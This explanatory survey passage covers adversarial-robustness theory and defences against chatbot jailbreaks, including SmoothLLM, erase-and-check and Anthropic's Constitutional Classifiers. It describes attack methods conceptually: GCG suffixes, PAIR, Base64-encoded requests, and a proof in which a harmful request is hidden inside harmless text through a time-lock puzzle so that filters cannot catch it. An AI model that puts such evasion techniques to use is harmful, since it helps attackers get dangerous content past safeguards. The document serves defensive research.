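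Finally, the law applies only when the weights aren't extremely large. A single weight with unlimited digits could pick out any smooth function from a list, so counting parameters would be meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with huge weights that breaks the law.

For two-layer networks with $m$ neurons, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved this up to a logarithmic factor for networks whose neurons compute piecewise-linear functions, including ReLU. Each such neuron puts creases in the network's function, and creases in different places can't cancel out. If the whole function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope can change by at most $2L$ at any crease. The function can therefore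 be described with moderate numbers even if the original weights were enormous, so the counting argument works again.

### An estimate for photographs

Bubeck and Sellke also tried applying the law to real data, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The main difficulty is choosing $d$. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so $d$ should be some effective dimension smaller than the pixel count.

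They first compared the law with results on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. This range is closer to the experimental results than the roughly 10,000 parameters they give for the classical rule of one parameter per equation.

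ImageNet has about 14 million photographs, each made up of around 200,000 numbers. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the effective dimension of the data was about a hundred times smaller than 200,000, and estimated that a robust model would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so they may have been too small.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke mention a published figure of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to about $6\times10^8$ parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They argue that the effective dimension may be higher because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Still, developers can't use the estimate to decide how large a model to build, because this one uncertain input can change it by a factor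 of a hundred.

### Does the factor of $d$ survive?

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the isoperimetry condition and allows any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$, so a million parameters in the worked example would be compatible with a constant of about 1 instead of 32.

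Both results are lower bounds, so the weaker one doesn't refute the stronger one where isoperimetry holds. The need for $nd$ parameters just hasn't been proved for data in general. Wu and colleagues note that models with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and take this as a sign that on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough. But a million is 20 times 50,000, so the original law could also explain this if the effective dimension is about 20.

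They also proved a lower bound on steepness that holds for any number of parameters. It is of order $n^{1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. As data accumulate in a fixed space, points with conflicting labels get closer together, so any function that fits them must become steeper. With a million examples, the bound is about 4 in 10 dimensions but only about 1.01 in 1,000, so it hardly matters in high dimensions.

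Robustness can take more parameters even without noise. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, asked how large a ReLU network must be to fit any set of $N$ points and give the same answer everywhere within a certain radius of each one. The size depends on $\rho$, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When $\rho$ is below $1/(5N\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, robustness takes no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For a million points in 1,000 dimensions, that threshold is about six billionths. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the lower bound for those points rises from a few thousand parameters to about a million, ignoring constants.

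The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes. Under isoperimetry and some mild conditions, they again found that a classifier needs about $nd$ parameters to fit noisy data while keeping that distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances. However, a model with a large average distance can still have a few very vulnerable inputs, which are the ones attackers look for.

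Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxed four other assumptions. The law still holds, with some extra conditions, for:

- inputs whose tails are heavier than a bell curve's
- mixtures in which some components satisfy isoperimetry much better than others
- models with several outputs
- training examples that depend on one another, as successive states of a random process do

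The last two bring the theorem a little closer to language models, which have many outputs and learn from running text. But the dependent examples must come from a stable process in which each state depends only on the one before, and ordinary text doesn't fit that description well.

Peter also gives explicit constants, which weaken the bound in the worked example. With a million parameters and the most favourable values the theorem allows for everything else, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 0.03 rather than 32. A function that equals +1 and −1 at random points about 1.4 apart must have a constant of at least 1.4, so the theorem adds nothing in this case. Peter didn't try to optimise the constants, and better ones may be possible. For now, the law describes how the required size grows with the data but doesn't give a usable number for a particular model.

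### Enough parameters may still not be enough

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that two simplified networks of the same size can differ in robustness. The first is a random-features model, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the second. Under their assumptions, and for a wide class of neurons, this model isn't robust at any size, because its sensitivity to small changes in the input grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples. The other model approximates a two-layer network in which training makes small changes to the first layer and leaves the second fixed. With neurons that respond identically to an input and its negative, this model is robust once it has about $nd$ parameters.

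The law also concerns the training data, whereas developers care about robust generalisation, which means performing well under attack on inputs that weren't in the training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can require a much larger network. About $nd$ parameters are enough to classify every training point robustly if the classes are well separated. Low error under attack on new points can require a network whose size is exponential in $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a surface with only $k$ dimensions, the requirement is exponential in $k$ instead. These exponential requirements are worst-case results, so real data may be much easier.

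Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up. They start from the fact that no model's average error on new data can be below the noise level $\sigma^2$. If a model has training error $\hat R$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, an attacker who can move inputs by up to $\rho$ can raise the training error to at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. The gap between the model's error under attack on new data and on training data is therefore at least

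$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With a noise level of 0.25, a training error of 0.16, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0475. A model that has memorised noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is.

More and colleagues used this to derive two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The general one is again of order $n^{1/d}$. The other applies only to models with small error under attack and depends on how far the attacker can move the input. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, so this work connects smoothness to robust generalisation but doesn't show that a larger model generalises better under attack.

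### What follows for jailbreaks

The law doesn't clearly apply to the pretraining of language models. The illustrative model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens has 100 tokens per parameter, far too many for it to memorise the randomness in all of them, although Von Berg and colleagues describe language models as large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. If each token counts as an example, the model also falls outside their theorem, which assumes at least as many parameters as examples.

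Safety training uses much less data, so a model could memorise the noise in it. The noise would include inconsistent decisions, such as refusing one borderline request and answering a nearly identical one. Suppose there are 100,000 examples with an effective dimension of 1,000, which is only a guess. Then $nd$ is $10^8$, and a model with 8 billion parameters exceeds it by a factor of 80, although it also needs those parameters for everything else it has learned. Tulu3 is that size, and jailbreak templates still worked on most requests. If the guess is anywhere near right, a shortage of parameters isn't what makes such a model vulnerable.

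A more basic problem is that the law concerns small changes to a continuous input, such as slightly altered pixels, which are the wrong kind of change for studying jailbreaks. The nearest equivalent for language models is an attack that shifts the embeddings slightly. A request rewritten in Base64 is far from the original, so a smooth model can refuse the original and answer the Base64 version. Smoothness also isn't always desirable. A chatbot should explain how to kill a frozen computer process and refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour, although the two requests may differ by only a few words.

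The law also doesn't establish whether a model becomes more robust by computing for longer. Bubeck and Sellke count a weight once however many times the network uses it, so running the same layers repeatedly adds no parameters. Their bound for a network with $D$ layers is of order $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which seems to allow a deeper computation to be smoother. They add that depth has almost no effect if the layers don't amplify their inputs too much, and that they know of no example in which depth makes a network as smooth as the formula allows.

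Under the counting argument, the gain might be small. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of digits, so a model's weights have a fixed number of possible settings. If the model reasons without any randomness, each setting gives one function from prompts to answers, however long it reasons. Longer reasoning changes those functions but doesn't increase their number, so when the law's assumptions hold, it can't remove the limit. It could still make a model much more robust if the model started far from that limit.

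## Is there a proof that computing after the input arrives helps?

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025, revised October 2026) proves that it helps on a task built for the purpose. On that task, a defender who computes after seeing the attack can withstand attackers who beat every model fixed in advance. The proof assumes that certain kinds of encryption are secure, and it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a chatbot safer. The paper belongs to a line of work on how much computing each side can do, whereas the law of robustness counts only parameters.

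### Robust models that are too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why classifiers fail under attack:

- no robust classifier exists
- learning one takes too much data
- the data are sufficient, but finding the classifier takes too much computing
- researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet

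They gave evidence against the explanation based on data. Suppose a developer has a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate classifiers, and the best of them has an error rate of $\delta$ under attack. The developer could test every candidate on the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors under attack. To get within $\delta'$ of the best error rate, the number of examples needed is about

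$$n \approx \frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|\mathcal{F}|,$$

up to a constant factor. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and both error terms at 1%, that is about 140,000 examples, which is a modest amount of data. But nobody could test $2^{1000}$ candidates one at a time.

Bubeck and colleagues built a task to show that computation can be the obstacle to robustness. It has two classes of points in $d$ dimensions. The points follow a bell curve in every direction except a few hidden ones, where the two classes lie well apart. Even in the hidden directions, many of the simple statistics match those of a bell curve, so measuring averages doesn't reveal those directions. A simple linear rule classifies unperturbed points well. A classifier that withstands large perturbations also exists, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find one that withstands even tiny perturbations.

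That class consists of statistical-query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. It includes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. On this task, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $d$, even if every average it receives is extremely accurate. The proof doesn't cover methods such as nearest neighbour, which compares a new point with individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those methods too but couldn't prove it.

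A follow-up in the same year based the hardness of efficient robust learning on cryptographic pseudo-random generators, which produce strings that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. If such generators exist, the hardness applies to every efficient algorithm. According to Gluch and colleagues, Degwekar and others later proved a partial converse, in which the failure of efficient robust learning can be used to build cryptographic tools.

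Limits on an attacker's computing power can also help the defender. Garg and others showed this in 2020 using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. On their task, an attacker with unlimited computing power could beat any classifier, but an attacker with a realistic amount could not beat them all, because it can't forge signatures. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found other settings where such limits don't help, because attackers with realistic computing power are as strong as unlimited ones.

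### A fixed defence and an active one

Gluch and colleagues measure each side's computing by the number of logic gates in its circuit, which is roughly its running time. In a fixed defence, the defender trains a model $f$ on examples and publishes it with a rule $R$ for flagging suspicious inputs. The rule can use random choices that the defender keeps private. The attacker studies the model and the rule, then sends an input $x_A$, and the published model has to answer it.

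The model must make few mistakes on ordinary inputs $x$. In addition, every attacker within a given budget must fail in at least one of two ways:

$$\Pr[f(x_A)\text{ is wrong}]<s \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big|\Pr[R(x_A)=1]-\Pr[R(x)=1]\big|\ge c.$$

Either the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate than it flags ordinary inputs. The numbers $s$ and $c$ set how strong the defence has to be.

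An active defence also starts with a published model and rule, but the defender computes more after the attacker's input arrives and gives a new answer. This answer replaces $f(x_A)$ in the first condition.

### A task in which every answer is a harder question

The task is based on a long computation that has to run one step at a time and that parallel processors can't speed up much. An input at level $\ell$ contains the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps, the number $\ell$, and a short proof that the state is right. A correct answer is a state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, also with a proof. From level 10,000, the answer must reach at least level 10,100. Gluch and colleagues call this a generative task because an input can have many correct answers.

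Four properties of the task make the proof work:

1. **Every correct answer is also an input, at a higher level.** Anyone who gets a correct answer can send it back as a harder question.
2. **A high level requires a lot of computing.** Nobody can produce a valid state near the end of the computation without doing roughly that many steps.
3. **Encryption hides the level of half the inputs.** The encryption is fully homomorphic, which means that a computer can work on the encrypted data without decrypting it.
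4. **The attacker can know the level of what it sends.** It can encrypt inputs under keys that it holds, decrypt the model's answers and check them.

Ordinary inputs are almost always easy. Half are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and each further level has half as many as the one before, so fewer than one in a trillion is above level 40. A fixed model can store a few states that the defender computed during training and return one of them as its answer, because a state from far along the computation correctly answers every question from well below it.

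To beat such a model, the attacker starts with an easy input, gets an answer, and sends that answer back as the next question. If the model keeps answering correctly, the level rises from 1 to $10^{12}$ in about two million rounds. Eventually the questions go beyond the last state that the defender could have computed in training, and the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed on and sends it.

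The defender can't recognise this question as unusual, because half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too. The attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted input the other half of the time to keep the proportions normal. The model gets at least about a quarter of the attacker's inputs wrong, and its flagging rule can't separate the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones.

The attacker also has to test the model on encrypted questions throughout. Otherwise the defender could publish a model weak on readable inputs and strong on encrypted ones, and the attacker would stop at a question that the model can answer once it is encrypted. The proof therefore uses identity-based encryption, in which each key belongs to a name. The examples give the attacker keys for some of the names.

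An active defence takes the state in the question and runs the computation for another $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps, working under the encryption if necessary, without needing to recognise the attack. An attacker with a budget of $10^{12}$ can't produce a question much above level $10^{12}$, so about a million steps are always enough.

### The theorem in numbers

Let $S$ be the training budget and $S_E$ the computing that the published model uses for each answer, where $S_E$ is much less than $\sqrt{S}$. Leaving out lesser factors, the theorem has two parts:

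- No fixed defence with training budget $S$ withstands every attacker of size $\sqrt{S}\cdot S_E$.
- An active defence with training budget $S$ withstands every attacker of size about $S$ by spending about $\sqrt{S}$ on each answer.

The table uses a training budget of $10^{12}$ and a published model of size $10^3$.

| | Fixed defence | Active defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
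| Computing per answer | $10^3$ | $10^6$ |
| Outcome | Loses to an attacker of about $10^9$ | Withstands attackers of about $10^{12}$ |

The fixed defence loses even though its training used a thousand times as much computing as the attacker did. On this task, extra training can't make up for too little computing at inference.

These numbers are only illustrations. The square root is a limiting case, and the exact exponent is $1/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ lies between one half and 1 and measures how well the computation resists shortcuts. With $\eta=0.9$, the active defence would use about 5 million per answer instead of 1 million. The lesser factors aren't small either, because they include the extra computation needed to work under encryption. If each basic operation of the scheme took 1,000 gates, training computation of $10^{12}$ would be too small for the theorem to apply.

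Gluch and colleagues proved a similar result for data. Here, an input's level certifies how many digital signatures its maker has seen, and each training example supplies a new signature. Again ignoring lesser factors, a fixed defence that trains on $K$ examples loses to an attacker with about $\sqrt{K}$ examples. An active defence can withstand attackers with up to $K/4$ examples by drawing about $\sqrt{K}$ new examples after the attack arrives. With a million training examples, that means a few thousand new ones.

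### How much of this applies to a reasoning model?

Gluch and colleagues describe their theorem as formal evidence that more inference compute can improve robustness, as Zaremba and colleagues observed in OpenAI's models. The theorem proves that this is possible, but not that it happens in a given language model. The active defence also differs from a reasoning model in several ways.

Most importantly, the active defence never uses the published model. It runs a separate computation that is certain to give a correct answer. A reasoning model, like KataGo's search, has to rely on the network the attacker is trying to fool. Gluch and colleagues say that their defence doesn't represent a model that reasons longer, and they leave open whether there is any task for which a robust defender must reuse its trained model.

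The advantage also depends on how much compute the published model can use per answer. Against a fixed defence, the attacker needs about a million answers at $10^3$ units of compute each, or $10^9$ in total. If the published model could use $10^6$ units per answer, the same attack would take $10^{12}$. The defender could then publish the active procedure as its model. So the theorem supports using more compute per answer, but not the idea that waiting for the attack helps in itself.

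The attacker in the theorem has less freedom than most jailbreakers. It can test the published model as often as its budget allows, but it sends its final inputs to the active defence without seeing how that defence responds. People who attack a chatbot can read each refusal and try again.

Finally, every question in this task has answers that are definitely right, and the defender can always reach one by doing more of the same work. This makes the task more like OpenAI's arithmetic exercise than a request for dangerous information, where the rules may not determine whether the model should answer.

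Tests on image classifiers are another reason for caution. Gluch and colleagues cite tests from 2022 in which Croce and others attacked defences that do extra computing on each image. When the attacks were adapted to these defences, none of the defences did better than fixed ones.

### When there is only one right answer

Gluch and colleagues reach a different result for classification tasks, where each input has a single correct label. They consider transferable attacks, in which one attack procedure fools every defender with resources within a given limit, and none of those defenders can tell the attack's inputs from ordinary ones. If one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a fixed defence.

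With a budget of $10^{12}$, and ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of these must exist:

- an attack of that size that fools every defender smaller than about $10^6$
- a fixed defence of that size that withstands every attacker smaller than about $10^6$

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game. One player chooses an attacker and the other a defender, from all circuits of size about $10^6$. The defender scores for labeling correctly and for telling the attack from an ordinary input. A standard theorem guarantees that each side has a nearly optimal strategy of picking at random from about $10^6$ of these circuits. A circuit that contains them all has size about $10^6\times10^6=10^{12}$, which is where the square comes from.

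If the game favours attackers, their mixed strategy is the transferable attack. If it favours defenders, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and checks it with the defenders' mixed strategy. The defender tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag inputs that the mixed strategy marks as suspicious or inputs that it labels differently from the classifier. A disagreement indicates an error because two different labels can't both be right. In a generative task, two different outputs could both be right, so this proof doesn't apply.

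The theorem's guarantees are weak. With one choice of settings, the attack makes defenders wrong at least 10% of the time while changing their flagging rate by less than one percentage point. If there is no such attack, the theorem guarantees a defence that gets fewer than 25% of an attacker's inputs wrong or changes its flagging rate on them by at least 0.005 percentage points. Such a defence could satisfy the theorem and still be useless in practice.

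The same check for disagreement can turn an active defence for a classification task into a fixed one, using about as much compute as the training and inference budgets combined. The theorem about active defences therefore has no counterpart for classification. The fixed version still does a lot of computing after the input arrives, but in the flagging rule rather than in producing the answer.

For some classification tasks, no realistic amount of inference compute helps. Gluch and colleagues give an example in which each input contains an encrypted bit and an unencrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model that reads the copy is always right on ordinary inputs. If an attacker replaces the copy with a random bit, any defender that can't break the encryption is wrong about half the time, however long it runs. Gluch and colleagues also show how to give any classification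 task the same weakness by adding an encrypted field.

### Why some models can't have a filter

A developer could instead put a separate filter in front of the model to reject harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can do this. The filter can learn from the model's responses to prompts it sends, but it has no access to the model's weights. It also has to let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

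The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square a number $t$ times in a row. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can shorten the exponent. Take $n=33$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver squares ten times, while the maker uses the factors 3 and 11 to reduce the exponent $2^{10}$ to 4 and computes $2^4=16$. With large primes and $t$ at a billion, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

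The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in harmless text. Language models choose each word partly at random, and the attacker uses the bits of the hidden message in place of that randomness. A filter too slow to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the result from an ordinary prompt. The language model in the proof recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

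Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering is impossible with any realistic amount of computing, but their proof assumes that the model cooperates with the attacker. The two must share a secret key, or the model must publish a key that attackers can use to send it messages. They also connect the problem to watermarks that survive editing, which extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

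There is also a proof that filters on a model's output can fail, even if they run for longer than the model. In the proof, the harm in an answer is locked inside a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter could solve in a realistic time. A jailbreaker couldn't unlock the answer either, so the result seems less relevant to jailbreaks than to plans whose harm appears only when someone carries them out, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

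Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost its victims more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but ordinary chatbots don't search their prompts for hidden puzzles, as the model in the proof is built to do. Requests in Base64 or a cipher are a milder version of the same problem, because the model may be able to read a request that a weaker filter can't.

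They conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that no method of building fast filters works for every possible model. A filter could still work well for the models people use.

The two impossibility results don't conflict with the theorem about active defences. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the time-lock puzzle and read the request. The model decodes the request before deciding whether to obey, so it is in a good position to refuse. This favours reasoning in the model over a fast check in front of it, provided the model has learned what to refuse.

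### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The theorems rest on different assumptions, and two of them need no cryptography at all.

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Robust classifiers that are hard to find (2018) | None, but the proof covers only statistical-query algorithms |
| A transferable attack or a defence for every learnable classification task | None |
| Active defence that uses extra computing | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, proofs that can be updated at every step, and problems that resist parallel computing |
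| Active defence that uses extra data | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that reveal nothing else |
| No fast prompt filter, and no output filter | Time-lock puzzles |
| No prompt filter when the model helps the attacker | One-way functions for a shared key, or public-key encryption for a published one |

The active defences require the strongest assumptions. The encryption must allow very long computations without each step needing more computing power, and the updatable proofs must remain secure as they grow. Gluch and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate the effect, not to find the weakest assumptions that would produce it.

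Homomorphic encryption usually relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security comes from learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small mistakes. Some systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that attacks certain structured lattices.

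The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) gives the attack's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ in the cases that matter most, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured versions of learning with errors can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but the generic version apparently still can. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack isn't practical because it gains an advantage only on lattices much larger than those in use.

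None of this overturns the theorems. Gluch and colleagues model both sides as ordinary circuits, so a quantum algorithm doesn't affect their result as stated. Anthropic reported no better attacks on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. According to CIRG, Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

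Attacks on unstructured lattices using ordinary computers have improved somewhat. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for some versions of learning with errors that takes about $2^{n/\ln\ln n}$ steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. At $n=1{,}000$, $\ln\ln n$ is only about 1.9. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and the theorems only need the encryption to resist polynomial-time attacks. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time. None of the theorems in the table assumes that conjecture.

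The time-lock puzzle based on repeated squaring is less secure, because a large quantum computer could factor $n$ and solve it quickly. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles based on a version of learning with errors, which may survive quantum attacks. If all these assumptions failed, the proofs that use them would no longer hold, but chatbots would be no easier to jailbreak, because their resistance has never depended on this encryption.

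## Can inference compute be spent on defence without longer reasoning?

Yes, a developer can run the model on several altered copies of a prompt, have it draft several answers and keep the safest, or use a separate model to check the conversation. The evidence is strongest for the separate check, which can take very little compute. Each method still requires the developer to anticipate something, though not always the form of the attack.

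The comparison of defences below uses the $2N$ rule and assumes a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

| Defence | What runs in addition | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over ten altered copies | Nine more prompts and answers | 10 times |
| Choosing among ten drafts | Nine more answers and a scoring model | At least 5.5 times |
| Longer reasoning | 2,000 more tokens | 3 times |
| Checking the prompt with up to 20 tokens erased | 21 runs of a filter a tenth of the model's size | About 2 times |
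| One classifier | A model a tenth of the size reads everything once | 1.1 times |

Ranking by delay would give a different order. Voting may produce an answer sooner than reasoning does, because ten copies can run at the same time, while a model writes its reasoning one token after another.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing, an older defence from image classification, combines a model's outputs on many randomly altered copies of an input. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted it to jailbreaks:

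1. The software makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random few percent of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the majority decides.
4. The user receives one answer, picked at random from the majority.

The method assumes that a few typos will break the attack. That is true of the strings GCG produces. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in such strings, some kinds of change cut the success rate below 1%. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, the vote defeats it with probability

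$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Ten copies raise the chance of a safe outcome to 99.4% when $\alpha$ is 80%, but lower it to 15% when $\alpha$ is 30%. Voting makes the usual result for a single copy more likely, so using more compute weakens this defence against attacks that tend to survive typos.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2, both older open models. With more than six copies of the prompt, each with some characters randomly replaced, both rates fell below 1%. PAIR, which writes fluent text, was harder to stop. Its success rate fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also optimised a version of GCG against an imitation of the defence, but it did no better than the ordinary one. An attacker who knew about the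 defence would more likely start from fluent text, which that test doesn't cover.

Typos also make harmless prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. One variant answers the original prompt if the vote allows it, and this avoided the loss on a test of following instructions.

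Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computation, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string and the defence needs at most 20. But the attacker can reuse the string, while the developer has to run the copies for every query. With ten copies, each query takes nine extra runs, so the defence's extra runs match the attack's 256,000 after about 28,000 ordinary queries.

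*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes altering prompts in ways that keep their meaning, such as paraphrasing, because random character changes reduce ordinary performance too much for the protection they give. A paraphrase should remove a string of nonsense and leave an honest question intact, but it will probably also preserve a role-play or a false excuse, since those are part of the prompt's meaning. A developer who relies on paraphrasing is therefore assuming that the attack depends on its exact wording.

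### Checking the prompt with parts removed

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed erase-and-check. The procedure removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$. It passes the full prompt and each shortened version to a safety filter, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If a harmful request has 12 nonsense tokens at the end and $d$ is 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure is guaranteed to reject the prompt if the filter flags that request.

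If the filter flags a harmful request with nothing added to it, no ending of up to $d$ tokens can get that request past the filter, whatever algorithm produced the ending. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which can be measured without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests, and 97% of safe prompts passed. A much smaller classifier, trained for the purpose, detected all 120 harmful test requests and passed 98% of safe ones.

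The guarantee takes much more computation when the attacker can put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end of the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens, erasing up to 20 from the end takes 20 extra checks, while erasing each block of up to 20 consecutive tokens in turn takes nearly 2,000. If up to six added tokens may be scattered anywhere, there are about 1.3 billion versions to check. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the small classifier needed 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

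Running more checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check independently flagged one safe text in a thousand, 21 checks would reject 2% of safe prompts and 2,000 would reject 86%. In practice, the errors are not fully independent. Kumar and colleagues trained the small classifier on shortened versions of safe prompts, and it still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when the defence erased blocks of up to 30 tokens.

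The team also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This has no guarantee, but it caught more than 90% of harmful requests with 20-token GCG endings, while the same filter without erasing caught none. The team had optimised those endings to fool the filter, not the whole procedure, so this result is weaker evidence than the certified rate.

Even the certified rate covers only attacks that add tokens to a request the filter would otherwise recognise, though developers don't have to predict which tokens. It doesn't cover translation, Base64 encoding or innocent-sounding rewording, because removing tokens from these prompts doesn't leave a harmful request that the filter would recognise.

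### Choosing among several answers

A developer can instead leave the prompt unchanged, generate several answers, and keep the one that a separate model scores as safest. A more elaborate search scores partial answers and drops the low-scoring ones early. This avoids generating them in full but requires running the scoring model far more often. SAFFRON, a method from 2025, needs fewer of these runs because its scoring model rates all possible next tokens at once.

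Search works only if the model sometimes produces a safe answer. If a jailbreak leaves a 30% chance of a safe answer, 16 independent drafts will include at least one 99.7% of the time. If it leaves a 1% chance, that falls to 15%. The scoring model also has to detect harmful answers. A developer with such a model could instead block a bad answer and send a stock refusal, which takes much less compute, so search is mainly useful for giving the user something better than a refusal.

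### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
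2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category.
3. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The team trains one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The second updates its rating after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

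Developers writing the constitution have to anticipate dangerous topics rather than attacks. The third step does add known attacks to the training data, so the method still relies partly on guesses about the form attacks will take. To test how well it generalised, the team built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and text transformations that were missing from the training examples. The guarded model refused over 95% of such attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The team set the classifiers' thresholds using its own collection of jailbreaks, which may have improved that result slightly.

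Anthropic tested an earlier prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. It told participants how the system was built. About 183 active participants worked for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for it to be deployed.

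The later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of that traffic than the model alone did, and added 23.7% to the compute for running the model. Its 95% result came from automated tests. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version.

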